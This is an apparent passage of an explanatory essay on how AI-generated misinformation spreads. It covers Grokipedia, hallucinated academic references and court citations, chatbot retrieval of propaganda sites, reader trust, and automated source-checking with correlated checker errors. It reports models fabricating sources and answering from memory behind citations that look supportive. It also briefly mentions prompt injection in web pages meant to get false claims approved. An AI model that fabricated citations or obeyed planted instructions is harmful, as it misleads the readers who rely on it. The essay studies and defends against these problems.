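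Musk mainly complains that Wikipedia's editors are biased to the left and repeat what he calls "legacy media propaganda". The charge has some support. Mohammadi and Yasseri cite early research that found a modest left-leaning slant in Wikipedia, which shrank over time. A determined group of editors also took over Croatian Wikipedia, though that group was nationalist.

The slant of Grokipedia's sources differs less from Wikipedia's than Musk's criticism might suggest. Mohammadi and Yasseri scored the political slant of the news outlets each article cited, based on the politics of the people who share those outlets on social media. The near-copies hardly differed from Wikipedia. The sources in the rewritten articles shifted right on average, although in many articles they shifted left. Across all the articles, the shift to the right was strongest in religion, history, and literature and art.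 Even the rewritten articles drew mostly on left-leaning news sources.

These scores don't show whether an article is fair, since a writer can use a left-leaning newspaper to support a conservative argument. They also don't show whether a shift corrected a bias or introduced one. Wikipedia's editors argue about bias in public, and readers who disagree can join in. Grokipedia's readers can only send suggestions to Grok, and outsiders can't tell how much Musk influences its decisions. Ryan McGrady, a researcher at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, told CJR that Grokipedia is "unambiguously one person's encyclopedia project".

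### How often chatbots cite it

Many people get information from Grokipedia without visiting it, because AI systems cite it in their answers. The best available count of these citations comes from Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools. Its March 2026 analysis, which DiResta and Robertson cite, found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia, mostly in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 25 million, roughly 70 times as many.

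Grokipedia's direct readership is harder to establish. The analytics firm Similarweb estimated 6.7 million visits to the whole site in June 2026. Grokipedia's own counter shows more than 83 million views since launch for the article on Barack Obama alone. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless traffic was once much higher or the counter includes visits by software.

Ahrefs published its count before the April freeze, so the count doesn't show whether chatbots relied on Grokipedia less once its articles stopped changing. A chatbot that cited the SpaceX entry in July would have sent its user to a page that didn't mention the company had gone public.

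## How plausible false claims spread, and why readers believe them

When ChatGPT cites Grokipedia, it uses another language model's text as evidence. The reader sees an answer with a source and may not realise that no person wrote or checked either. False claims could acquire respectable sources long before chatbots existed, but only if several people were careless.

### How a joke gets a footnote

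In July 2008 an American student, Dylan Breves, edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that people also called it the Brazilian aardvark. He had made the name up. Eric Randall described what happened next in *How a Raccoon Became an Aardvark*, a 2014 article in The New Yorker:

1. The nickname stayed in the Wikipedia article without a source.
2. Writers picked it up, and it appeared in British newspapers and an academic book.
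3. The Wikipedia article gained a footnote for the nickname, citing a 2010 article in the Telegraph.

This is circular sourcing, with a newspaper cited as proof of the joke it had repeated. Such a footnote can pass Wikipedia's usual check because the newspaper does contain the name. The cellist's invented debut was easier to disprove, since anyone who opened the cited article would have found nothing about her. To catch the coati joke, a checker had to compare dates. The page history showed that the nickname was added in 2008, and Randall found no earlier use of it online.

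An honest mistake can spread in much the same way. In 1887 Jaroslav Hlava published a Czech article on dysentery, *O Uplavici* ("About Dysentery"). A German journal printed a summary but left out his name, and later writers mistook the title for the author's name. El Louadi writes that a medical index listed "O. Uplavici" with a doctorate. Other writers cited this nonexistent doctor for about 50 years, until Clifford Dobell uncovered the mistake in 1938.

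Copying is a problem because people often check a doubtful claim by looking for a second source. Suppose three websites each get dates wrong 10% of the time. If they work independently, the chance that all three are wrong about a particular date is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If two of them copied the third, it is one in ten. A reader who finds the same date on all three usually can't tell whether the sites copied one another.

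### From a private answer to a cited source

A chatbot's error can gain supporting sources as people repeat it. Suppose a chatbot invents 1931 as the year a bridge opened, and a user puts the date on a village website. A Wikipedia editor then cites the website. When someone else asks a chatbot that searches the web, it answers "1931" and links to both pages. The answer matches its sources, so checking them wouldn't reveal the error.

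The original answer was private, so nobody can look up when the date first appeared, as Randall could with the nickname. Retrieval also repeats the error to everyone who asks, whereas the nickname spread only when another writer copied it.

Websites that publish AI text in bulk give such errors many more places to start. Next, a French technology news site, had identified about 1,000 AI-made French-language news sites by January 2025 and nearly 20,000 by November 2026. These figures come from *IA et faux médias* (Truong, 2026), a joint statement by Next and Wikimedia France, an association that supports Wikipedia. Some of the increase may reflect better detection, since people have sent Next more than 5,000 reports through its browser extension.

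According to LaLIST, French Wikipedia has roughly 30,000 references to 2,187 of these sites. That is more than a tenth of the sites on Next's list, with an average of about 14 references each.

The figure counts references rather than false claims, and an AI-generated site may have copied a true story from a real newspaper. Next also decides by eye whether a site is mostly AI-generated, although volunteers who checked its earlier list of just over 800 sites cited by Wikipedia found no false positives. Even when the claim is true, citing such a site defeats the purpose of Wikipedia's sourcing rule, because probably nobody read the text before it went online.

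Volunteers planned to clean up references to 31 of the sites in December 2026, one site a day. At that pace, getting through all 2,187 sites would take about six years. Starting with the most-cited sites would remove more references sooner. The partners also plan to block new references to sites on the list.

### Papers that nobody wrote

Invented references are among the easiest AI errors to count, because a cited paper either exists or doesn't. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in about 2.5 million papers from four archives. They searched for each title in scholarly databases and then in Google Scholar. Some real references fail this search because of formatting errors or gaps in the databases, so they used the failure rate before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the excess as hallucinations.

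By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles, and 1.91% in SSRN, which hosts unreviewed papers in the social sciences, law and the humanities. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four archives gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming the trend continued to the end of the year.

Many authors seem to have accepted a few references a chatbot suggested without looking them up. On arXiv, an archive used mainly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points. The share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points, so a few fraudulent authors can't account for most of the increase in unmatched references.

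An audit published in *The Lancet* in May 2026 also found a steep rise in fabricated references. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues examined nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. One in 2,828 papers from 2023 cited a paper that didn't exist, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and about one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). The audit checked 97.1 million references and flagged 4,046 of them, in 2,810 papers, according to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*.

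The two audits found the same trend but differ on the size of the problem. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 invented references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz's team found there in more than three years. Practical Neurology points out that Topaz's audit excluded references without a PubMed identifier, which many invented papers presumably lack, and didn't estimate how many fabrications it missed. Zhao's method could overcount, because it would also count references that became harder to match after 2022 for other reasons. The true number probably lies between the two.

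Neither audit proves that AI caused the whole increase. Topaz's team also mentions deliberate misconduct and paper mills, businesses that sell fake research papers. But Zhao and colleagues found that arXiv subfields with more signs of AI-assisted writing also had more invented references (a correlation of 0.44).

### How an invented reference gets past experts

Invented references often look right because models combine familiar names and topics. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, describes an invented reference that listed several prominent researchers in the field as coauthors. They hadn't written anything together that year. Zhao and colleagues found that when the names in an invented reference matched real people, those people had published 69% more papers than the people named in comparable real references. A reader who recognises the names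 has less reason to look up the title.

Authors can introduce invented references even when they don't ask a chatbot for sources. In July 2026 *PNAS* retracted a commentary on the ageing brain. Its authors had asked Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PubMed identifiers into formatted references, which seemed to be a clerical job, and hadn't checked the results. Most of the dozen or so references didn't turn up in public databases, according to 李 and 梅 (2026), in *谁的锅？*.

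Knowing about hallucinations doesn't always help people catch them either. Topaz told the journalist 林姿辰 that he began his audit after an AI tool added an invented reference to a commentary he was polishing. He had checked the references but missed it, and a journal editor caught it. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports invented references in nearly 300 papers from three major conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025. Half of the papers were from the most recent conference, and many of the researchers who wrote them study language models.

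Invented references are still rare in most fields. *Testing Our Foundations* confirmed only 30, in 14 papers. But at the field's largest conference in the audit, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

Review before publication doesn't catch most invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, who don't systematically check bibliographies. Zhao's team also followed 2,241 biology papers with unmatched references from first draft to journal publication, and 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. Correction after publication is even rarer, and at the time of Topaz's audit, journals had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the affected papers. A Wikipedia editor who finds a nonexistent source can remove it immediately, but a journal reader has to persuade the journal's editors to act.

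Topaz found 16.7 invented references per 10,000 review articles, compared with 10.6 per 10,000 other papers. An error in a review can affect doctors and policymakers who never read it if a clinical guideline relies on the review's conclusions.

An invented reference can also acquire evidence that it exists. Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries with no real publication behind them. A researcher who looks up such a title will find a match, much as a reader checking the coati's nickname found it in the Telegraph. Language models also train on many of the papers that cite these works, so they may learn the invented titles. Authors can be invented too. La Nación's *Un estudio detectó autores “fantasmas” de IA en publicaciones académicas* (2026) reports a preliminary study that found 1,655 records crediting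 academic work to apparently fictitious authors.

### Court cases that never happened

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers tried to support a claim against an airline by citing at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court questioned the citations, they submitted what they presented as copies of the decisions, but ChatGPT had invented those too. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*.

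Damien Charlotin's database records court decisions that find or imply that someone relied on hallucinated material, along with a few in which AI use was only alleged. It had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee had counted 100 suspected or confirmed cases by late October, according to his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026).

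The problem may be shrinking. Charlotin counted 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He credits better AI models and tools for the decline and doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem for the courts.

The most recent counts are probably too low, however, because Charlotin finds some cases late. His database listed 1,455 cases on 17 May, but the latest totals imply that courts had decided roughly 1,600 by then. The count also omits invented cases that nobody noticed. Even if lawyers cite fewer invented cases, they may cite real cases for things they don't contain as often as before, and those errors take longer to check.

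A 2025 study cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) found that legal research tools that retrieve documents hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, so users still need to check their answers. People can also encounter false AI claims without choosing to use a chatbot. In *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*, guestposter (2026) quotes a Guardian report that a senior British prosecutor cited an imaginary precedent in the High Court. The precedent reportedly came from an AI answer in an internet search.

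Courts are better placed than journals to catch citation errors because the opposing side has a reason to look up every case. A peer reviewer gains little by checking a bibliography, and someone using a chatbot alone has no opponent to check its answers.

### Text written for chatbots to find

Propagandists can influence a chatbot by publishing pages that it may retrieve. They are most likely to succeed on subjects that reliable publishers have ignored, where their pages face little competition. Repeating a claim across many sites can also make it look as though several sources agree. The sites don't need many human readers if search systems find them.

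The best-known example is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that republish claims from Russian state media and other sources in many languages. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network about a third of the time. NewsGuard chose claims that the network was known to spread, so the result doesn't measure how often ordinary users encounter them.

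Later that year, Alyukov and colleagues reported much lower rates in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. Of the answers they collected from four chatbots, 5% repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites. They concluded that a shortage of reliable sources explained these answers better than successful manipulation. This finding is more reassuring about the network's reach than about obscure subjects in general, because anyone with an interest in such a subject can fill the gap in sources.

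Propagandists can also plant text in Wikipedia. Chatbots pick up new edits quickly, so a sentence planted on a quiet page can reach people who never visit that page, even if it doesn't stay up long. Editors can at least remove it, unlike text on the propagandist's own website.

### When trust is warranted

Trust is warranted when it matches how reliable the source is. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time about common medicines but only 60% of the time about local history, a reader whose trust is warranted relies on it much more for medicines than for history. A reader who trusts it equally on both subjects trusts the history answers too much, the medicine answers too little, or both.

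Readers don't seem to find AI text less credible than encyclopedia text. In *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (2023), Huschens and colleagues showed 606 English-speaking participants text written by people or by a language model, presented as a Wikipedia page, a ChatGPT answer or plain text. Participants gave similar credibility ratings whichever format they saw. They also rated the human and AI text as about equally competent and trustworthy, but found the AI text clearer and more engaging. The experiment didn't test whether readers could spot errors, so it can't show that their trust was warranted.

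Long explanations can also mislead readers. Steyvers and colleagues reported in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 that people overestimated how often language models' answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident even though the answers were no more accurate.

Citations can raise trust in an answer whether or not they support it. Ding and colleagues tested this in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025). Participants asked questions and received a commercial chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and others random. They trusted answers with citations significantly more, even when the citations were random. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less.

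Repetition can also make claims seem truer. Fazio and colleagues found in 2015 that people rated statements as truer if they had seen them before, even when the statements contradicted something they knew. A claim that has spread from a chatbot to a website and then to Wikipedia may therefore seem more believable just because the reader has seen it three times.

### How often people open the source

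Few people check an AI summary against its sources. Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked a link inside Google's AI summary on only 1% of visits to search pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one.

In *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (2020), Piccardi and colleagues found that readers of English Wikipedia clicked a reference about once in every 300 page views. This may help explain how so many footnotes there can fail to support their sentences. It also means that Wikipedia's advantage can't come from readers who check more often.

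One reader's check on Wikipedia can help everyone who reads the page later. Suppose 3,000 people read a false sentence there, and one in 300 opens its footnote. Ten people then have a chance to notice the error, and any of them can delete the sentence. If a chatbot gives the same false claim to 3,000 people in private, and one in 100 opens the source, thirty people can discover the error, but the other 2,970 won't hear about it.

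The example is generous to Wikipedia, because many readers who find an error don't know how to fix it or can't be bothered, though only one of the ten has to fix it.

### What chatbots can do for false beliefs

Chatbots can also weaken false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, published in *Science* in 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to describe the theory and their evidence for it. A language model then argued against that evidence in a short conversation. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 99.2% true, 0.8% misleading and none false.

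Wikipedia's editors can't easily tailor an article to each reader, because they can't ask what has persuaded that reader. The researchers had told the model to argue against the conspiracy theory, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model is wrong. Danry and colleagues found in 2025 that deceptive AI explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

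Accurate advice doesn't always help people judge the news. DeVerna and colleagues published an experiment in *PNAS* in 2024 in which a language model assessed news headlines for participants. It correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but participants became no better overall at telling true headlines from false ones. They also believed true headlines less when the model wrongly called them false.

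Some people make the opposite mistake of distrusting AI too much, and may reject a correct answer because a model wrote it. Altay and Gilardi ran experiments with 4,976 participants in the United States and Britain, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2024. Participants rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate, even if the headlines were true or a person had written them. The label lowered ratings about a third as much as labelling a headline "false" did.

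### How many people falsehoods reach

Many false claims reach few people. Grinberg and colleagues studied the Twitter accounts of 16,442 American voters during the 2016 election and reported in *Science* in 2019 that 1% of the accounts received 80% of the exposure to fake news sources. Most of these voters saw little fake news, and those who saw the most had often chosen to follow such sources.

Readers can also spread obvious nonsense without a chatbot's help. El Louadi cites a study of 4,709 deliberately absurd Facebook posts, in which people already drawn to similar stories supplied 78% of the likes and 81% of the comments. A like doesn't prove belief, but these people apparently didn't need a post to be plausible to engage with it.

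AI-generated news sites reach far more than this small audience, at least in France. GESTE's *Un quart des Français consultent des sites générés par l’IA* (2025) reports that 251 of them reached 15.7 million people a month, nearly a quarter of the population. All 251 had appeared among the 1,000 sites that Google's Discover feed recommended most. By April 2026, the 250 most visited such sites reached nearly 40% of the population, according to Truong.

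GESTE represents online publishers, which compete with these sites, but the audience research company Médiamétrie took the measurements. The 40% of the population reached in a month includes anyone who made one brief visit, and the page they saw may have been accurate, so the figure doesn't show how many people were deceived. Still, people can now end up on dubious websites without seeking them out.

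### Fewer visitors to Wikipedia

Chatbots depend on Wikipedia's articles but give people less reason to visit them. Kitson reports that human traffic to Wikipedia has fallen by 8%, while visits by AI bots have grown. In October 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation had announced that human traffic in recent months was down by about that much from the same months of 2024. It had just improved its bot detection and found that some visitors it had counted as human were bots.

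In *Wikipédia nourrit les IA, mais l'encyclopédie peut-elle survivre à leur appétit ?*, Claessens (2026) describes a worry about AI systems that use Wikipedia without always sending back readers, contributors or revenue: fewer readers will eventually mean fewer volunteers and donors, and therefore less review. This is plausible because most people presumably read Wikipedia before they edit it.

*Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu et al., 2025) found some evidence that ChatGPT draws readers and editors away from Wikipedia articles. The study compared articles whose content resembled ChatGPT's answers with articles that didn't. Among popular, newly created articles, views and edits fell more for the similar ones after ChatGPT's launch. The study measured activity on particular articles, so it doesn't establish that Wikipedia as a whole has lost reviewers. Some editors may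 have moved to other articles.

An 8% fall in readers doesn't necessarily cause an 8% fall in reviewers. People who only want a quick fact, such as the capital of Mongolia, are unlikely to become patrollers, and they are also the readers a chatbot can most easily satisfy. Patrollers find new edits through the recent-changes list, which works the same however many people read the articles.

Readers matter more for errors that patrollers miss. A novelist discovered that Zhemao had invented a silver mine after trying to learn more about it. If every visitor has the same small chance of noticing and reporting an error, an 8% drop in visitors would extend an error's typical life from 100 days to about 109. That is a modest increase, but a much larger drop, or one concentrated among curious readers, would be more serious. While the error lasts, chatbots may repeat it to people who never open the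 article and so can't help correct it.

Jimmy Wales calls the fall in human traffic to Wikipedia "meaningful" but "not a disaster". Wikipedia relies on donations, so it doesn't lose advertising income when fewer people visit, though those who never visit won't see its appeals for money. It has also signed agreements with several large technology companies, and Wales wants AI firms to pay their share of the cost of serving millions of automated requests. He thinks AI agents could alert editors to niche news they would otherwise miss, but he wouldn't let the agents edit articles.

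## Whether a checkpoint can be built for model output

Jimmy Wales doesn't want AI agents to edit Wikipedia, but an agent could look for mistakes and leave the editing to people. A language model can compare a sentence with its source in seconds, while a volunteer may need half an hour. If models made checking as easy as they have made writing, the argument's third premise would be false, and AI misinformation might be hard to police only until somebody built the missing checks.

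### Errors in Wikipedia's best articles

Models already find errors that Wikipedia's reviewers have missed. Every day for a month from 5 October 2025, the Wikipedia editor Tilman Bayer gave ChatGPT a link to the day's featured article and asked it to find at least one error. Only 0.1% of articles are featured, and each of these has passed a community review that covers accuracy. *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles* (Bayer, 2025) reports that ChatGPT found a valid error in 28 of the 31 articles. Bayer had corrected 35 errors by the time he wrote it.

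The summary box for 70 Pine Street, a New York skyscraper, listed 70 floors, but the article's introduction gave 67. An apparent vandal had changed the number in 2020. Bayer also reverted an edit that the same IP address had made to another article, and that edit had also lasted more than five years. In another article, a unit-conversion template had turned five miles into ten kilometres, an error that was hard for editors to spot in the source text.

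ChatGPT also raised some false alarms. It flagged a sales figure of 64 million for the video game Terraria as unsupported by the cited news article, but the article gave the figure in a passage comparing Terraria with another game. It also corrected a statement about British coins but offered a source that didn't support the correction.

The 90% is the share of articles with at least one error, not the share of claims that were wrong. Bayer considered a few of the errors nitpicky, and nobody else judged the results. The prompt also implied that every article contained an error, which makes false alarms more likely. Still, these articles had passed Wikipedia's most demanding review, and a one-line prompt was enough to find mistakes in them.

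Bayer often had to spend considerable time learning about a subject before he could decide whether ChatGPT was right. The program CLAIRE looks for contradictions between articles and gives each fact a score, but it leaves the decision to an editor because Semnani and colleagues found that models weren't accurate enough to confirm contradictions alone. When Wales tried using ChatGPT to help review an article, editors replied that its output was full of mistakes, according to 404 Media's *Jimmy Wales Says Wikipedia Could Use AI*.

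### How a program checks a footnote

Bayer asked for any error at all. A narrower task is to check whether each cited source supports its sentence, which usually takes five steps:

1. Split the text into separate claims.
2. Fetch the source cited for each claim.
3. Find the passages most relevant to the claim.
4. Judge whether those passages support the claim, contradict it or do neither.
5. Flag, rewrite or remove any claim that lacks support.

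These steps could catch the cellist's invented debut, because the newspaper article in the footnote doesn't mention her. But the program has to identify whom "she" refers to. It may lose the name if it extracts only the sentence, but extracting the whole paragraph means checking several claims at once.

Fetching the source is often harder. According to a discussion in Wikimedia Phabricator's *[Signal] Identify cases where reference does not support published claim*, a website may block the program or show it only part of an article. The program could then wrongly report that the source doesn't contain the claim. Archived copies help, but some websites have started blocking archives too. Volunteers' tools also work less well when several footnotes support different parts of one sentence.

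*SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a system that writes fact-checking articles and can use a model to revise them. The model checks each sentence and, if one is unsupported, must rewrite it, replace its citation or remove the unsupported content. Replacing the citation is risky if the model treats the sentence as fixed, because it may then look for a source to match.

### Real references, missing support

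Programs are fairly good at recognising references that don't exist. *CiteCheck* (2026) reports 88.9% accuracy in classifying physics citations as exact, slightly wrong or seriously wrong, with invented citations counted as seriously wrong. A program like this could catch many of the invented references that journals publish, but not the main problem in Wiki Education's audit, which was that real sources didn't contain the claims cited to them.

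Checking whether a source supports a claim takes more steps, and each can fail. In *RefVerifier*, Mocan (2026) tested a program meant to help peer reviewers. The program found open-access text for 57.6% of references and located the relevant evidence in 68% of complete papers. If both rates applied to the same set of references, it would find the evidence for about 39 of every 100. In a full test on eight manuscripts, 71% of its verdicts were correct. That accuracy is useful to a reviewer who would otherwise check nothing, but it is far too low for deleting sentences automatically.

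A model can also answer from memory and attach a convincing citation. To test this, *Cited but Unused* (2026) changed a fact in every document that a model retrieved. If the model still gave the original fact and cited one of these documents, it couldn't have taken the fact from that document. A separate program then scored how well each cited passage supported its claim. These scores were almost useless for finding the claims that came from memory, with an AUROC of 0.53. Guessing would give 0.5, and a score that perfectly separated those claims from the others would give 1.

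Still, a plain text search would have separated most of the claims that came from memory from those taken from the documents. The original fact was missing from the cited passage in all 35 cited claims that came from memory, while 96.5% of the claims taken from the documents had their fact in the passage. The search would work less well on ordinary prose, where a source may give the same fact in different words. The experiment also used small models, so it doesn't show how a leading model would do as the checker.

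Models can correct themselves when a check gives them the right evidence. In *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026), a Qwen model made unsupported final claims in 33 of 512 cases. It corrected all 33 when given evidence that ruled them out, but none when given an uninformative reply. In a separate experiment, automatic checking reduced errors by a net 10 in 64 cases and didn't make any correct answer wrong. With so few cases, the true rate of such harm could still be nearly 5%.

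### When most alarms are false

Wikipedia editors can already click on a footnote to run a tool that checks its source. Alaexis, who maintains the tool, reports in *AI Source Verification* that it catches about 70% of citations that don't support their claims and wrongly flags fewer than 15% of good ones. Alaexis found a real problem in roughly one of every 20 to 50 references checked.

As with AI-text detectors, the value of a flag depends on how common the problem is. The table applies a 70% detection rate and a 15% false-alarm rate to 1,000 citations.

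| Citations that fail | Failures caught | Failures missed | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 21 | 9 | 146 | 13% |
| 27% | 189 | 81 | 110 | 63% |
| 80% | 560 | 240 | 30 | 95% |

The 3% rate is within the range Alaexis reports, and 27% is the failure rate Walden and colleagues found in biographies. These two rates probably differ because a claim can be correct even if its source lacks part of it. The 80% rate is an illustration of text that somebody pasted from a chatbot without checking it.

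Even a tool that mostly raises false alarms can save time. Suppose a volunteer needs five minutes to read each source. Checking all 1,000 citations would take 83 hours and, at the 3% rate, find 30 failures, or one every 2.8 hours. Checking only the flagged citations would take 14 hours and find 21, or one every 40 minutes. The tool cuts the time per failure found to about a quarter, but it misses nine failures.

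A fourfold saving is substantial, but a model that cuts an hour's writing to a minute makes writing 60 times faster, so on these figures the third premise still holds. Better software could change that, especially if it raised fewer false alarms and editors used it on text they already had reason to suspect.

Chatbots' footnotes may be easier for a program to check. Wunsch told Wiki Education's September panel that chatbots favour free online sources over authoritative books and paywalled scholarship, so a program can open more of what they cite. Someone trying to get a falsehood past the program would have a better chance by citing a rare book, which it probably couldn't open.

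Wikipedia still needs people to check claims, even with volunteers' tools. In July 2026, Wiki Education was still looking for a way to check claims against sources across Wikipedia. Three months later, 林 reported that Lebleu had warned that a volunteer's source checker still made mistakes.

### Two checkers with the same blind spot

How much a second checker helps depends on whether it misses the same false claims as the first. Suppose a text contains 100 false claims and the first checker misses 20 of them. A second checker that also misses 20% of false claims would leave four if its mistakes were independent of the first's, but all 20 if it missed the same claims.

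Real pairs of checkers fall between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the chance that both accept a false claim:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the checkers' miss rates, and *ρ* is the correlation between their mistakes, which is 0 if the mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If both miss rates are 20%, the formula becomes 0.04 + 0.16*ρ*.

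| Correlation between mistakes | False claims left out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4 |
| 0.26 (average for models from different families) | about 8 |
| 0.36 (average for models from the same family) | about 10 |
| 1 (identical) | 20 |

The two middle correlations come from Gorbett and colleagues' tests of 15 models whose weights anyone can download. The researchers applied classifiers to the models' internal activity, but the models' written answers had a similar average correlation of 0.25. The 20% miss rate is only an illustration.

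Choosing models from different families helps only slightly. In the tests, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs, compared with 8.9% in mixed pairs. With another type of classifier, the mixed pairs did slightly worse. The accuracy of each checker matters more than its family. If two checkers from the same family each missed 10% of false claims, and their errors had a correlation of 0.36, both would miss about four false claims in 100. Two independent checkers that each missed 20% would do equally well.

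Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared mistakes without knowing the right answers. They asked models to judge opposite claims separately, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two models accept both claims, both must have made a mistake. But if they accept only the false one, their answers are consistent, and the test can't distinguish them from correct answers.

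More capable models won't necessarily make more independent mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of this overlap could come from mistaken answer keys, because good models that gave the same correct answer would be marked wrong.

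Giving the checker a source should help with facts that neither model knows, but models can also misread the source in the same way. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one short text supported or contradicted another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391. The number of independent votes they were worth is therefore

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

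The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model's 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 5.1% of the items. Unanimous answers were right only 90.9% of the time, though a reader who saw all nine models agree would probably feel very sure.

Many of Kohli's items were ambiguous, and the answer counted as correct was whichever one most of 100 people had chosen. Clear dates and names should be easier to check. Human judges' errors also overlapped, but their votes were still equivalent to 5.79 independent ones. Adding a person to a model's check is therefore likely to help more than adding another model of similar accuracy.

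Asking one model the same question repeatedly has a similar weakness. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) collected 265,000 answers to difficult science and mathematics questions and found that models could be consistently wrong. Disagreement between answers is a good reason to doubt them, but agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

### Checking answers before anyone reads them

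A chatbot company could run a source checker on every answer before showing it to the user. This would cover private answers without making anyone's conversation public, which Wikipedia's kind of review can't do.

The cost would come mainly from reading sources. Suppose an answer makes seven claims, each with a source of 5,000 tokens. The checker has to read 35,000 tokens to approve perhaps 500. At an assumed 10 cents per million tokens, that costs about a third of a cent per answer. Checking a billion answers a day would cost $3.5 million daily, or nearly $1.3 billion a year. A company could save money by checking only the claims where mistakes do the most harm, such as medical advice and accusations against named people.

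The checker also needs a rule for claims it can't settle. Saeed and Razniewski sampled claims from encyclopedia articles that models had written from memory and found that 68.4% were true, while another 30.5% couldn't be settled using Wikipedia and a set of selected websites. If the checker followed Wikipedia's rule on the burden of proof, it would remove all the unsettled claims, including an unknown number of true ones. A chatbot could instead keep the unsettled claims and mark them as unconfirmed, but users might soon ignore a warning that appeared in almost every answer.

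A program inside the chatbot can also make mistakes that nobody else can see. If it wrongly deletes a true sentence before the user sees the answer, the user doesn't know anything is missing. On Wikipedia, the page history preserves deleted sentences, so another editor can restore them. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue that people must be able to contest moderation decisions and that models can't take responsibility for them. They would let models assist people or supplement their discussions. They also warn about prompt injection, in which text contains instructions meant to manipulate the model reading it. Someone could put such instructions in a web page to get its false claims approved.

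An automatic check can prevent errors in private answers, and the links it provides can make claims easier to trace, but it doesn't let strangers see or challenge those answers. To allow that, the company would have to keep a record that users could choose to share, and make a person available to hear appeals.

On the open web, readers can run a checker themselves. The Decoder describes an experimental browser extension from the Wikimedia Foundation called Citation Needed. The user selects a sentence on any website, and the extension finds relevant Wikipedia passages and asks ChatGPT whether they support it. The extension works only for subjects that Wikipedia covers, and it would confirm an error that the website had copied from Wikipedia. It also warns only the person who uses it and leaves the web page unchanged.

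### Notes that opponents agree on

Community Notes, the fact-checking feature on X, adds a correction where every later reader can see it. Its scoring system tries to prevent one political side from outvoting the other. Wojcik and colleagues described the method in *Birdwatch* (2022), named after an early version of the feature. The software predicts each person's rating of a note as

*μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ

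The first two terms are the average rating and how generously this person usually rates. The product *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ measures how well the note fits the person's viewpoint, which the software infers from past ratings. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the note's appeal to people regardless of viewpoint. In the published method, a note needed an *i*ₙ of about 0.4 to appear. If only one side likes a note, the software attributes its popularity to viewpoint and *i*ₙ stays low.

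Published notes seem to be accurate, at least on some subjects. Allen and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in 2024 that about 97% of a sample of 205 notes on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. But agreement is slow, and many notes never reach it. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found in 2025 that more than 90% of about 1.7 million submitted notes had never been published.

Delay limits the effect of even a good note. Slaughter and colleagues estimated in *PNAS* in 2025 that a note, once attached, reduced reposts of a misleading post by 46%. Over the post's whole life, the reduction was only about 12%, because most of the sharing had happened before the note appeared.

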